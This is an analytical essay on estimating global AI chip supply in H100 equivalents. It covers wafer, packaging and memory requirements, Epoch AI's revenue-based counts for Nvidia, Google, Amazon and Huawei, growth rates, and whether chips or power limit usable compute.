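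Training can run into the memory limit as well if a developer spreads it over enough chips. Epoch AI repeats speculation that GPT-4's training used batches of up to 60 million tokens. A batch of that size would give each of 16 million chips fewer than four tokens, far below 330. The developer would have to split the model's layers across groups of about 90 chips, which would spend more time communicating. Epoch AI assumes that batches will grow with models, which would ease the problem, but it acknowledges that utilisation gets worse with scale. The 40% utilisation figure that worked for Llama's 16,000 chips may well be too high for 16 million.

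### From chips to materials

Epoch AI converts chips into materials with three formulas, which amount to:

logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM = chips × memory per chip ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because the dies and memory in a failed package are also lost. Chip designers and TSMC don't disclose most of these quantities, so Epoch AI uses a range for each uncertain input.

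Dean's figures for the H100's total performance and its performance per square millimetre imply a die of about 814 mm². Judging by his size comparisons, each of the B200's two dies is about that size. A die can't be much larger, because lithography machines print an area of only 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time. A designer who wants more silicon has to join several dies together.

A 300 mm wafer with an unusable edge of 3 mm has room for about 60 dies of this size. Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced dies at 50–85%, with large dies at the lower end. At a yield of 70%, 42 of the 60 dies work, enough for 21 B200s.

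The packaging yield has to be inferred from cost estimates. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost to HBM, $1,100 to packaging, less than 15% to the logic dies, and about $1,000 to packages that fail. Losing $1,000 for every working package, which contains just under $5,000 of materials, implies that about one package in six fails. That leaves 17.5 finished B200s per logic wafer. Epoch AI says that yields for this kind of packaging improved through 2025, so the number per wafer is probably somewhat higher now.

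The same cost estimate gives a rough check on the die yield. A wafer from the 5 nm generation costs about $17,500. If it yields enough dies for 21 B200s, the dies cost about $830 per chip, which is below the 15% ceiling of $960. At a 50% yield they would cost nearly $1,200 per chip, so the true yield is probably above 60%. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed 28 working H100 dies per wafer, a yield of less than half. That figure is close to the number of H100 packages that fit on a packaging wafer, and using it probably overstated how many logic wafers the H100 needed.

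Epoch AI prices a packaging wafer for Blackwell at $17,000. At a packaging cost of $1,100 per chip, that implies about 15 packages per wafer. The dimensions give a similar count, since two dies and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 mm cover about 2,600 mm², and roughly 13 rectangles of that area fit on a wafer. Epoch AI notes in its cost model that the price of a packaging wafer varies with package size and the number of memory stacks, so either count could be off by a few.

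With 15 packages per wafer and 192 GB of HBM per chip, the bill comes to:

| Material | 1 million B200s (2.5 million H100e) | 100 million H100e, all as B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 57,000 | 2.3 million |
| Packaging wafers | 80,000 | 3.2 million |
| HBM | 230 million GB | 9.1 billion GB |

The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) uses Epoch AI's chip sales data, which count a B200 as 2.5 H100e. On this basis, a world stock of 100 million H100e would take about as many logic wafers as the world's 5 nm factories produced in 2025, but five times as many packaging wafers as TSMC could process that year.

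### The wafers in a gigawatt

Other forecasters start from electrical power. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. DRAM is the memory that is stacked to make HBM and also used unstacked in the servers.

Patel gave these numbers in conversation, without showing how he got them. Blackwell's specifications provide a rough check. Chip power is about half of facility power, and Nvidia's B300 is rated at 1,400 watts, so a gigawatt would support about 360,000 of them. At 17.5 chips per wafer, that takes about 20,000 logic wafers, or 25,000 if Rubin has 20% more silicon than Blackwell, as Dean projected. Patel's 3 nm figure is more than twice as high. Nvidia's chips have drawn more power with each generation, and if Rubin does too, a gigawatt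 will support fewer chips and the gap will be wider.

Some of the difference presumably comes from conventional processors and network chips in the same racks, and from lower yields on a new design. But the definition of a gigawatt could explain most of it. If Patel meant a gigawatt of chip power, that would supply about 710,000 chips, and their logic would require between 41,000 and 49,000 wafers.

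The memory requirements also fit this reading. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM in eight stacks of twelve dies, so each die holds 3 GB. About 500 dies of 11 by 11 mm fit on a wafer, so a wafer holds at most 1.5 terabytes. The HBM for 710,000 chips would take nearly 140,000 wafers before any losses, and defects could easily raise that to 170,000. The HBM for 360,000 chips would take only 70,000 wafers, although the servers' ordinary memory might account for much of the rest.

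Patel did refer to data-centre capacity, so this doesn't settle what he meant. But his figure for wafers per gigawatt could be off by about a factor of two, and so could his estimate of how much EUV lithography a gigawatt needs, because it depends on that figure.

The logic wafers are a small part of the cost of a gigawatt. At Epoch AI's median price of $20,000 per wafer, 55,000 wafers at 3 nm cost $1.1 billion, while Patel puts the whole gigawatt at roughly $50 billion. An AI company short of wafers could pay double for them and add only about 2% to its total cost.

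### Why supply can grow faster than factory output

Nvidia's leading chips have become several times faster in a few years. In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 reaches about 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the H100 10¹⁵ and the B200 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Patel puts Rubin at about 5 × 10¹⁵, and Dean projected 6 × 10¹⁵.

Much of this growth does not increase the world's supply of compute, because the newer chips also use more silicon. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but has twice the area, so its performance per square millimetre is only 25% higher. Packaging losses remove most of that gain. A logic wafer yields about 44 H100e when made into B200s, compared with about 41 when made into H100s, assuming 97% of the simpler H100 packages succeed.

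Dean avoids the problem by counting area instead of chips:

chip area produced × performance per unit of area = H100e produced

He measures area in H100-sized chips and sets the H100's performance per unit of area (its *performance density*) at 1. His projections, from April 2025, were:

| Year | Area produced (H100-sized chips) | Average performance density (H100 = 1) | H100e produced |
|---|---|---|---|
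| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million |

Between 2024 and 2027, the area that factories produce grows 4.5-fold and performance density grows 2.7-fold, so the supply of new compute grows twelvefold. If density stayed at its 2024 level, 2027 output would equal only about 22 million H100e. A forecaster who assumed that compute grows only as fast as wafer output would miss more than half of 2027's new compute.

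Dean expected density to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, following a historical trend measured by Epoch AI. He checked this against Nvidia's plans, projecting that Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon. That is a density gain of 2.5 over three years, almost exactly the trend. He expected most of the gain from Blackwell to Rubin to come from the move to TSMC's 3 nm process, which he credited with a factor of 1.7. His figure for 2027 is slightly above the trend because he expected AI companies to produce many chips specialised for inference.

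The equation is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its two factors, silicon area and density. In 2025, area seems to have grown more than Dean projected, and density less. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used $3.1 billion of logic wafers in 2024 and $7.0 billion in 2025. Since it assumes constant prices for each process, the area of silicon must have grown by a factor of about 2.3, well above Dean's 1.6. Newly installed compute grew 2.7 times, which implies that density grew only about 1.2 times. The comparison is rough because some of those wafers went into chips that had not been installed by the end of the year. Still, a small density gain is plausible for 2025, because Nvidia switched from the H100's generation to Blackwell, which uses the same generation of TSMC's process. Density tends to improve in steps, when designers move to a new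 process, so a steady growth rate of 1.35 times a year can easily be wrong for any single year.

The gain also depends on the number format. Patel points out that Nvidia optimised the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 for 8-bit, and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. If developers can use the shorter formats, each square millimetre of Rubin will do more useful work than a comparison at 8 or 16 bits suggests. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 4-bit training would not become practical, and called that assumption conservative.

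Greater density in logic doesn't reduce the need for memory. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM and the B200 has about 76 GB per H100-equivalent (H100e), so memory makers had to increase their output almost as fast as compute grew. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 in Epoch AI's data but 288 GB of HBM, or about 114 GB per H100e. For chips like that, HBM output has to grow faster than the supply of compute. Dean's identity gives the right total only if memory and packaging keep up with the logic.

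## How many AI chips are being made, and how is that known?

No company or government publishes a count of all the AI chips made worldwide. Nvidia reports revenue but seldom units, Google and Amazon keep most of their chips for their own data centres, and analysts disagree about Huawei's output. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, mainly Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, released on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI now estimates that the chips sold by about the end of 2025 total roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It infers most of this from financial data, using a different method for nearly every chip designer.

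Most installed AI hardware can't be counted directly because it doesn't appear in public data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gathered public data on more than 500 systems, which held an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. That percentage itself depends on estimates of chip production and sales.

### Nvidia

For each Nvidia chip, the calculation amounts to:

chips sold = data-centre revenue × share from computing hardware × this chip's share of that hardware revenue ÷ average price

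Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. The compute part includes some software and cloud rental, which Epoch AI assumes make up 1–4% of it. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down sales by chip, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from what executives say on earnings calls. It takes prices from press reports and analysts.

July to September 2024 is a convenient quarter to work through, because Nvidia was selling mainly the H100, the H200 and the H20, a version weakened to comply with US export controls on China. The quarter falls near the middle of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025), so that year's average quarter is a fair stand-in:

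| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue, fiscal 2025 | $115.3 billion |
| Without networking | $102.3 billion |
| Average quarter | $25.6 billion |
| Without software and cloud (3%) | $24.8 billion |
| H20 revenue (13%) | $3.2 billion |
| H20s sold, at $12,200 each | 264,000 |
| H100 and H200 revenue (87%) | $21.6 billion |
| H100s and H200s sold, at $28,200 each | 765,000 |

The quarterly table in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives 274,000 H20s and 791,000 H100s and H200s combined, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000 for the combined figure. The shortcut comes within 4% of both estimates.

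Most of that range comes from uncertainty about price. Epoch AI assumes that the average H100 or H200 sold for between $25,000 and $32,000 in 2024. In the example, the lower price gives 863,000 chips and the higher price gives 674,000. Press reports put the price of an H100 at $20,000–25,000 by late 2024. Epoch AI uses a higher range because the H200 costs more and because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts also count as compute revenue.

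The product mix matters too, because a billion dollars of H100s is about 35,000 H100e, while a billion dollars of H20s is about 12,000. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so the 274,000 H20s sold that quarter added only 41,000 H100e to the world's supply.

Jensen Huang's statement of October 2025 provides a rare check on Epoch AI's model. Besides the 3 million Blackwells, he reported 4 million Hoppers, the generation of chips that includes the H100, again excluding China. The model estimates 2.54 million Blackwells and 4.3 million Hoppers. Converted to H100e, its total is about 7% below Huang's.

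The Hopper figure is no longer much of a test of the method. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. This was a sensible use of the disclosure, but the adjusted count can't be independently checked against the same number. The Blackwell count, which is 15% too low, is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

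Huang also said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. Rounding, server parts and sales of lesser chips could each explain some of the difference, but Epoch AI hasn't fully resolved it.

AMD, a smaller rival, gets the same treatment, with the added difficulty that it reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors.

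### Google and Amazon

Google has historically used its TPUs itself or rented them out through its cloud, so it has no chip sales to report. But its supplier Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue for fiscal 2024. Based on remarks by Broadcom's management, Epoch AI assumes that 65–70% of this came from custom processors and the rest from networking. It then subtracts the $987 million that Meta reported spending with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google.

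To get a price per chip, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make. A 60% margin gives a price of about $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. Plausible margins of 50–65% give prices from $10,000 to $14,300. Outside estimates for the same chip range from $8,000 to $13,000, so the number of TPUs is less certain than the number of Nvidia chips.

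The mix of models is a larger problem in estimating Google's chips than Nvidia's. The TPUv5e counts as 0.2 H100e and costs about $2,700, while its successor, the v6e, counts as 0.93 and costs about $4,100. A million dollars therefore buys three times as much computing power in v6es as in v5es, so a forecaster has to know when Google switched. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches models faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

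Google's share of Broadcom's revenue has also become harder to isolate. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* adds that shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all increasing. A count of TPUs should include Anthropic's, though perhaps at a different price, but not the chips for OpenAI and Meta. At the TPUv7's estimated price, every billion dollars of revenue wrongly attributed to TPUs adds about 190,000 H100e to the count.

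Amazon's chip production is even harder to estimate, because the outside firms that help design its Trainium chips earn much less from them than Broadcom does from the TPU, and Amazon doesn't regularly publish volumes. In January 2026, You and colleagues therefore based their estimate on data centers. They estimated that two campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million Trainium2s, and guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s. This gave a total of 2.5 million, with a range of 2–3 million.

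You et al. also had an independent estimate. Early in 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2s would be produced that year, based on how much of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was going to each customer's chips. They thought this forecast now looked too low.

On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2s had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure as the total for 2024 and 2025 and now assigns about 1.1 million of them to 2025, at the low end of Morgan Stanley's range. (The word "landed" could mean delivered or running, which Epoch AI thinks might shift the total by about 10%.)

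Two errors explain the gap. Epoch AI now thinks that the two campuses held about a million chips at the end of 2025, so the original count of chips there was about 25% too high. The campuses also held nearly three quarters of all Trainium2s, rather than the half originally assumed. The second error was larger, and it came from the step with the least evidence. Morgan Stanley's forecast may have been partly lucky, since it was made before most of the chips were produced. But an estimate based on packaging capacity covers all of a customer's chips, wherever they end up, so it doesn't require guessing how many are in buildings nobody has looked at.

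### Chinese chips

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer, faster 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

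The speed of the chips is also uncertain. Published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's resulting estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

That interval is almost certainly too narrow. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Bernstein's figure would come to about 395,000 H100e, well below the interval's lower bound, and the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips would come to no more than about 155,000 H100e. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its table that readers should not take the Huawei intervals too literally.

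Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are much easier to count because its annual report gives unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 cheap chips for small devices, which leaves about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Each counts as roughly 0.26 H100e, so the year's sales equal about 29,000 H100e. Cambricon's reported target for 2026 is 500,000 chips.

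These doubts hardly affect the world total. Huawei's 530,000 H100e is about 5% of what all the designers sold in 2025, and halving it would lower the total by 2–3%. The doubts matter much more for estimates of how much China can make for itself. China also imports chips, so its production alone doesn't show how much compute it has. Using customs records as well as production data, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72% in the United States. In April 2026, Epoch AI also began to include Nvidia chips smuggled into China in its estimates of who owns AI chips. This doesn't change the world total, because the smuggled chips are already included in Nvidia's revenue.

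### The world total

The total of 20 million H100e is well above the 15 million that Epoch AI first announced. Most of the increase was probably the last quarter of 2025, when the designers sold about 4.5 million H100e, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses the same measure:

| Designer | H100e sold, October–December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
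| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Nvidia's share of all the compute sold since 2022 is also over 60%. The shares would be slightly lower if the count covered every designer. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most are probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks that chips from the omitted designers together provide less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

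Quarterly shares can fluctuate. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. That is double Google's figure for both the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so nearly all of the growth came in the third quarter. Over the three quarters, TPU shipments grew about as fast as the market's recent trend, so Google's share has probably not changed much.

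The growth rate depends on the period. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). But that average includes 2023, when the H100 arrived just as ChatGPT created demand for it. Adding up the rows of Epoch AI's table gives sales of about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a sixfold rise. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

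After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while, because there are so few older chips compared with new ones. This explains Epoch AI's finding that the stock grew faster than new installations in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. A forecaster starting from late 2026 should therefore use 2.5 rather than 3.3. Over three years, using 3.3 would make the forecast 2.3 times as large.

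Growth may have slowed further during 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect buyers moving from one generation of chips to the next. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July, but Tom's Hardware reported that they brought in $20 billion in the following quarter.

If sales have kept to the 2.5-fold trend since the end of 2025, the designers sold about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September. This extrapolation would put supply slightly ahead of Dean's 2025 forecast, which implied a stock of about 40 million at the end of 2026.

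Other estimates of the whole market are roughly consistent with Epoch AI's. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts production in 2023 at about a million H100e. Epoch AI's figures for that year add up to 1.3 million, of which Nvidia made 1.1 million. However, the post relied partly on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the two estimates share their most important input.

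*Narrative* (2026), by the research firm TechInsights, puts the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue averaged $37 billion a quarter between February and October of that year, and Google's TPUs and AMD's chips added about $5 billion. The remaining gap of about $16 billion isn't alarming, because Nvidia's revenue was rising through the year and TechInsights appears to include conventional processors used for AI. But the number of chips can't be reliably determined from the dollar total, because the price per chip is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

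### From sales to a stock

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips by adding up all sales since a starting date, without deducting retired chips. The main series starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, because earlier evidence is scarce.

AI chips probably last between three and six years, according to Epoch AI, so some of those sold in 2022 and 2023 may already have been retired. This has little effect on the total so far. In the quarterly table, sales were about 0.3 million H100e in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023. If every chip lasted exactly three years, about a million H100e would have been retired by the end of September 2026, or 2–3% of a total of 40 million. If every chip lasted six years, none would have been retired yet.

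Retirement would matter much more if growth slowed. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, 6% of all chips ever sold are more than three years old. If sales grew only 1.5-fold a year for long enough, that share would rise to 30%, and adding up all past sales would overstate the working stock by more than 40%.

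## Why is chip output used to stand for the whole supply of compute?

AI chips need power, a cooled building and network links to run, but forecasters count only the chips. They have two reasons, which they often don't distinguish. The first is that chips are the binding constraint, so the number of chips determines the amount of compute. The second is that chips are the easiest input to count, and companies will provide enough of everything else to run them.

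Either reason can hold without the other. If buyers ordered only as many chips as they could power, power would be the binding constraint, but a count of chips would still give the right total because manufacturers would not make chips they couldn't sell. The second reason is therefore enough for estimating how much compute exists today. Forecasting the compute available in 2030 from planned factory capacity also requires the first reason, because the factories will run full only if their customers can install the chips.

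Published forecasts rely on both reasons. Dean projects the stock of chips from wafers, packaging and memory, then calculates the power they will need, which rises from 5 GW in 2023 to 62 GW in 2027. He puts about 50 GW of that in the United States. This is a small share of the national generating capacity of 1,350 GW, but he expects that capacity to grow by only 70 GW from its 2025 level, and AI would take more than half of the increase. Europe 2031 uses the first reason to argue that more data centres in Europe probably wouldn't raise the world's total compute, because the supply chain already makes chips at close to its maximum rate and a new site would only change where they go.

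### The smallest-input model

The idea of a binding constraint rests on a simple model. If every chip needs a fixed amount of each input, then:

usable chips = the smallest of (chips made, power ÷ power per chip, building space ÷ space per chip, network capacity ÷ network capacity per chip)

Suppose factories have made 10 million chips and each needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Running them all takes 14 GW. If data centres have only 12 GW connected, about 8.6 million chips can run and 1.4 million sit idle. Making another million chips would add no usable computing power. Connecting another gigawatt would let about 710,000 more chips run. A second gigawatt would be enough to run all 10 million, and the number of chips would then become the limit.

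In this model, a chip count never understates the supply of compute. It is exact when chips are the limiting input, which here requires at least 14 GW of power and enough of everything else. With 12 GW, it overstates supply by 17% (14 ÷ 12).

A chip count that is too high can still give the right growth rate if the same share of chips runs each year. Suppose that a year later the number of chips and the connected power have both grown 2.5-fold, to 25 million and 30 GW. Then 21.4 million chips run, and usable compute has also grown 2.5-fold. If power has only doubled, to 24 GW, then 17.1 million chips run and usable compute has only doubled.

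Delays between production and installation have a similar effect. If the stock of chips produced grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip starts running three months after it is made, the running stock is always about 20% below the total produced, since 2.5^(−0.25) is about 0.80. Both still grow at the same rate because the delay is constant. But if the delay lengthens from three months to six over a year, the gap widens to about 37% and the running stock only doubles that year.

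The model overestimates the world's supply, because chips and power belong to different companies. If one company has 6 million of the chips but only 6 GW, and another has 4 million chips and 8 GW, together they have exactly the 14 GW that 10 million chips need. But the first company can run only 4.3 million of its chips, while the second has 2.4 GW to spare. Companies can rent capacity to each other, but mismatches like this do occur. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in March 2026 that Google was installing Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs to fill its data centres. He also said that data-centre delays were holding up capacity at Oracle, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so Google was apparently short of both TPUs and buildings.

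The model overstates the effect of power shortages, because a chip can run on less than its full power. Dylan Patel guesses that doubling the power per square millimetre of a chip might raise its performance by only 20%. If the same relation held below today's power levels, an owner could run all 10 million chips on 12 GW and lose about 4% of their output, instead of the 14% lost by switching off 1.4 million chips. The real loss would probably be larger than 4%, since performance tends to fall faster as power gets lower, but it is still likely to be less than 14%.

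### Will the other inputs follow?

Anyone who has bought chips has a strong reason to find power and buildings for them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Dean, 2025) puts chips at 60–70% of the cost of a data centre and power generation at about 7%. If chips lose all their value in three years, as the essay assumes, and a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion, the chips for it lose $0.8–1 billion in value each month they wait for a building. Their owner can therefore afford to pay much more for the other inputs to get them sooner.

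Chip orders also depend on the availability of other inputs. Broadcom's sales forecast already allows for the availability of data-centre sites. Dylan Patel describes companies in the chip supply chain checking that there was enough circuit-board and memory capacity before Nvidia got more wafers. This makes chip counts a more reliable measure of existing compute. However, a shortage of sites could also reduce chip sales, and a forecaster who attributed the fall to limited factory capacity would draw the wrong conclusion about later years.

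### How long things take to build

The usual argument that chips are the tighter limit begins with construction times. Dylan Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data centre takes less than one. Amazon has built some data centres in as little as eight months.

Long construction times cause a shortage only when demand grows faster than suppliers planned for. If they could predict demand, they would start building earlier. Dean reported in 2025 that TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year. Suppose a supplier plans for that rate, but demand doubles every year. If the supplier needs one year to add capacity, it will fall 20% short before it catches up, and if it needs two and a half years, it will fall 43% short.

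The difference in construction times is smaller than Dylan Patel suggests, at least for the largest sites. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean say that a new data centre of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build. TSMC's extra 3 nm factory in Tainan is due to reach volume production 15 to 20 months after the company announced it, although work on the site may have started earlier. On these numbers, the two take about equally long. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean also show how data-centre builders could underestimate demand. If the big cloud companies plan for spending to grow 30% a year for five years but then want 40% growth, they will be about 20 GW short in 2030.

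The difference is clearer once the building is finished, because filling a data centre usually takes less time than equipping a chip factory. Zhang reports that TSMC has completed its second factory in Arizona and is installing the equipment, but volume production won't start until the third quarter of 2027, nine months to a year later. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says its largest customers got their first Rubin systems into production in about a month. That is a supplier's account of its best customers, and Dylan Patel knows of cloud companies that take six months to get new GPUs running, though that is still less than the wait at TSMC's factory.

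The data-centre and chip industries have also been able to grow without new construction, by taking over capacity built for something else. Data-centre companies used to buy the sites and power equipment of closed steel mills and aluminium plants, but Dwarkesh Patel and Dean say that these companies now have to build from scratch. AI chips have taken factory capacity from phones and PCs. Dylan Patel says in one part of his interview that AI can't take much more of this capacity, and in another that falling phone sales will free more memory for AI.

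TSMC's revenue suggests that it could still move some production to AI chips. Zheng reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. If TSMC replaced all of its smartphone business with high-performance computing, that segment would get a one-time increase of 31%. The world's AI compute grows that much in three or four months.

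### How many suppliers there are

Chips come from far fewer suppliers than power does. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic chips, and ASML makes every EUV machine. Only three companies make the most efficient kind of gas turbine, but Dylan Patel tracks more than 16 that make gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines and fuel cells. A data centre that can't get one kind of generator can buy another, usually at a higher price, but a chip designer that TSMC turns away has almost no other supplier. Even Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, may not become an independent alternative. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, and TSMC's chief executive insists that the company would have to operate it.

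But a dominant supplier can still have spare capacity. TSMC was just as dominant in 2023, when AI chips used at most 3% of its 5 nm and 3 nm production. Dean cites reports that those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Concentrated production makes a shortage harder to escape, but it doesn't prove that a shortage exists.

TSMC's dominance makes chips easy to count, since a few companies' accounts cover most of the market. It also seems to support the claim that chips are scarce, though much less strongly. This is probably one reason why forecasters treat the two justifications for using chip output as if they were one.

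### Caution after past slumps

Chip suppliers have often lost money by building too much capacity. Memory makers did so in 2023 and stopped building factories. Dylan Patel says that by 2024 people could have foreseen that AI models working through longer texts would need much more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this, the companies took another three to six months to start building, and the factories will take two years to complete. He therefore expects little new memory capacity before late 2027 or 2028. TSMC is also cautious, and when capacity is short it favors conventional processors over AI chips because it expects the market for them to grow more steadily.

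Dwarkesh Patel and Dean point out that makers of power equipment are cautious too. In the early 2000s, demand for electricity seemed about to soar, so General Electric, Siemens and others greatly expanded their turbine factories. Demand then collapsed, and the excess capacity almost bankrupted some of these companies. At normal profit margins, a new factory for turbines, transformers or copper wire only pays off if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Patel and Dean assume a life of five years for TSMC's factories, and they consider that assumption very conservative. By that measure, a slump would threaten makers of power equipment more than chipmakers, so caution alone is a poor reason to expect chips to be scarcer than power.

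A better reason is that chips pass through a longer chain of cautious companies. In Dylan Patel's account, Nvidia plans for a little less than AI developers ask for, and each supplier further up the chain trims the figure again, sometimes by half. If four companies in a row each plan for 90% of what their customer wants, the last plans for 66% of the original request. ASML is near the far end of this chain and has suppliers of its own, such as the lens maker Zeiss.

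A buyer with enough money can remove much of the risk that makes suppliers cautious. Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is investing billions more at another packager, SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Kinsus, which makes the base layers that chips sit on, will expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Buyers could do the same for power. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean calculate that paying double for 100 GW of gas turbines would cost an extra $100 billion, equal to 20 years of capital spending by the three largest turbine makers.

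TSMC no longer looks especially cautious. It plans to spend $60–64 billion on capacity in 2026, after spending about $150 billion over the previous five years, and has nearly 25 projects under construction. Zheng reports that TSMC's capital spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than in the past three years. Most of that spending will come too late to affect output in 2026, which depends largely on decisions made in 2023 and 2024. Past caution should count for much less in a forecast for 2029 or 2030.

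### What rents can show

When Dylan Patel reported H100 contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, against a cost of $1.40, short-term rents were falling. They fell by about 23% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on data from Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity. The high contract prices may have had more to do with a few AI developers' expected needs than with a general shortage.

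By autumn the shortage was hard to dispute. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October. Measured against Dylan Patel's cost figure, almost half of that rent is profit. The median advertised price was $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) says that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Transaction prices are the safest of these to use because many customers pay less than the advertised rate.

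The size of the year's increase is less certain. The Russian report says that H100 rents rose 54% after 1 January and H200 rents 143%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also uses Ornn's data but gives 35% and 160%. Rents change so quickly that a gap of a few days between the two sets of figures could explain some of the difference. On 7 September the H100 rented for $3.28 on Ornn's measure, 22% more than a month earlier.

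All of these numbers show that running chips are scarce, but not why. The hourly rent for an H100 also covers its power, its space in a building and its network connection. In the smallest-input model, a shortage of any of these reduces the number of running chips and raises the rent. The Russian report similarly notes that Ornn's data don't account for the availability of hardware, data-centre capacity or power. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) suggests that companies are turning to the H100 because they can't get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. That is plausible, but companies would also turn to the H100 if too few sites were ready for the new chips.

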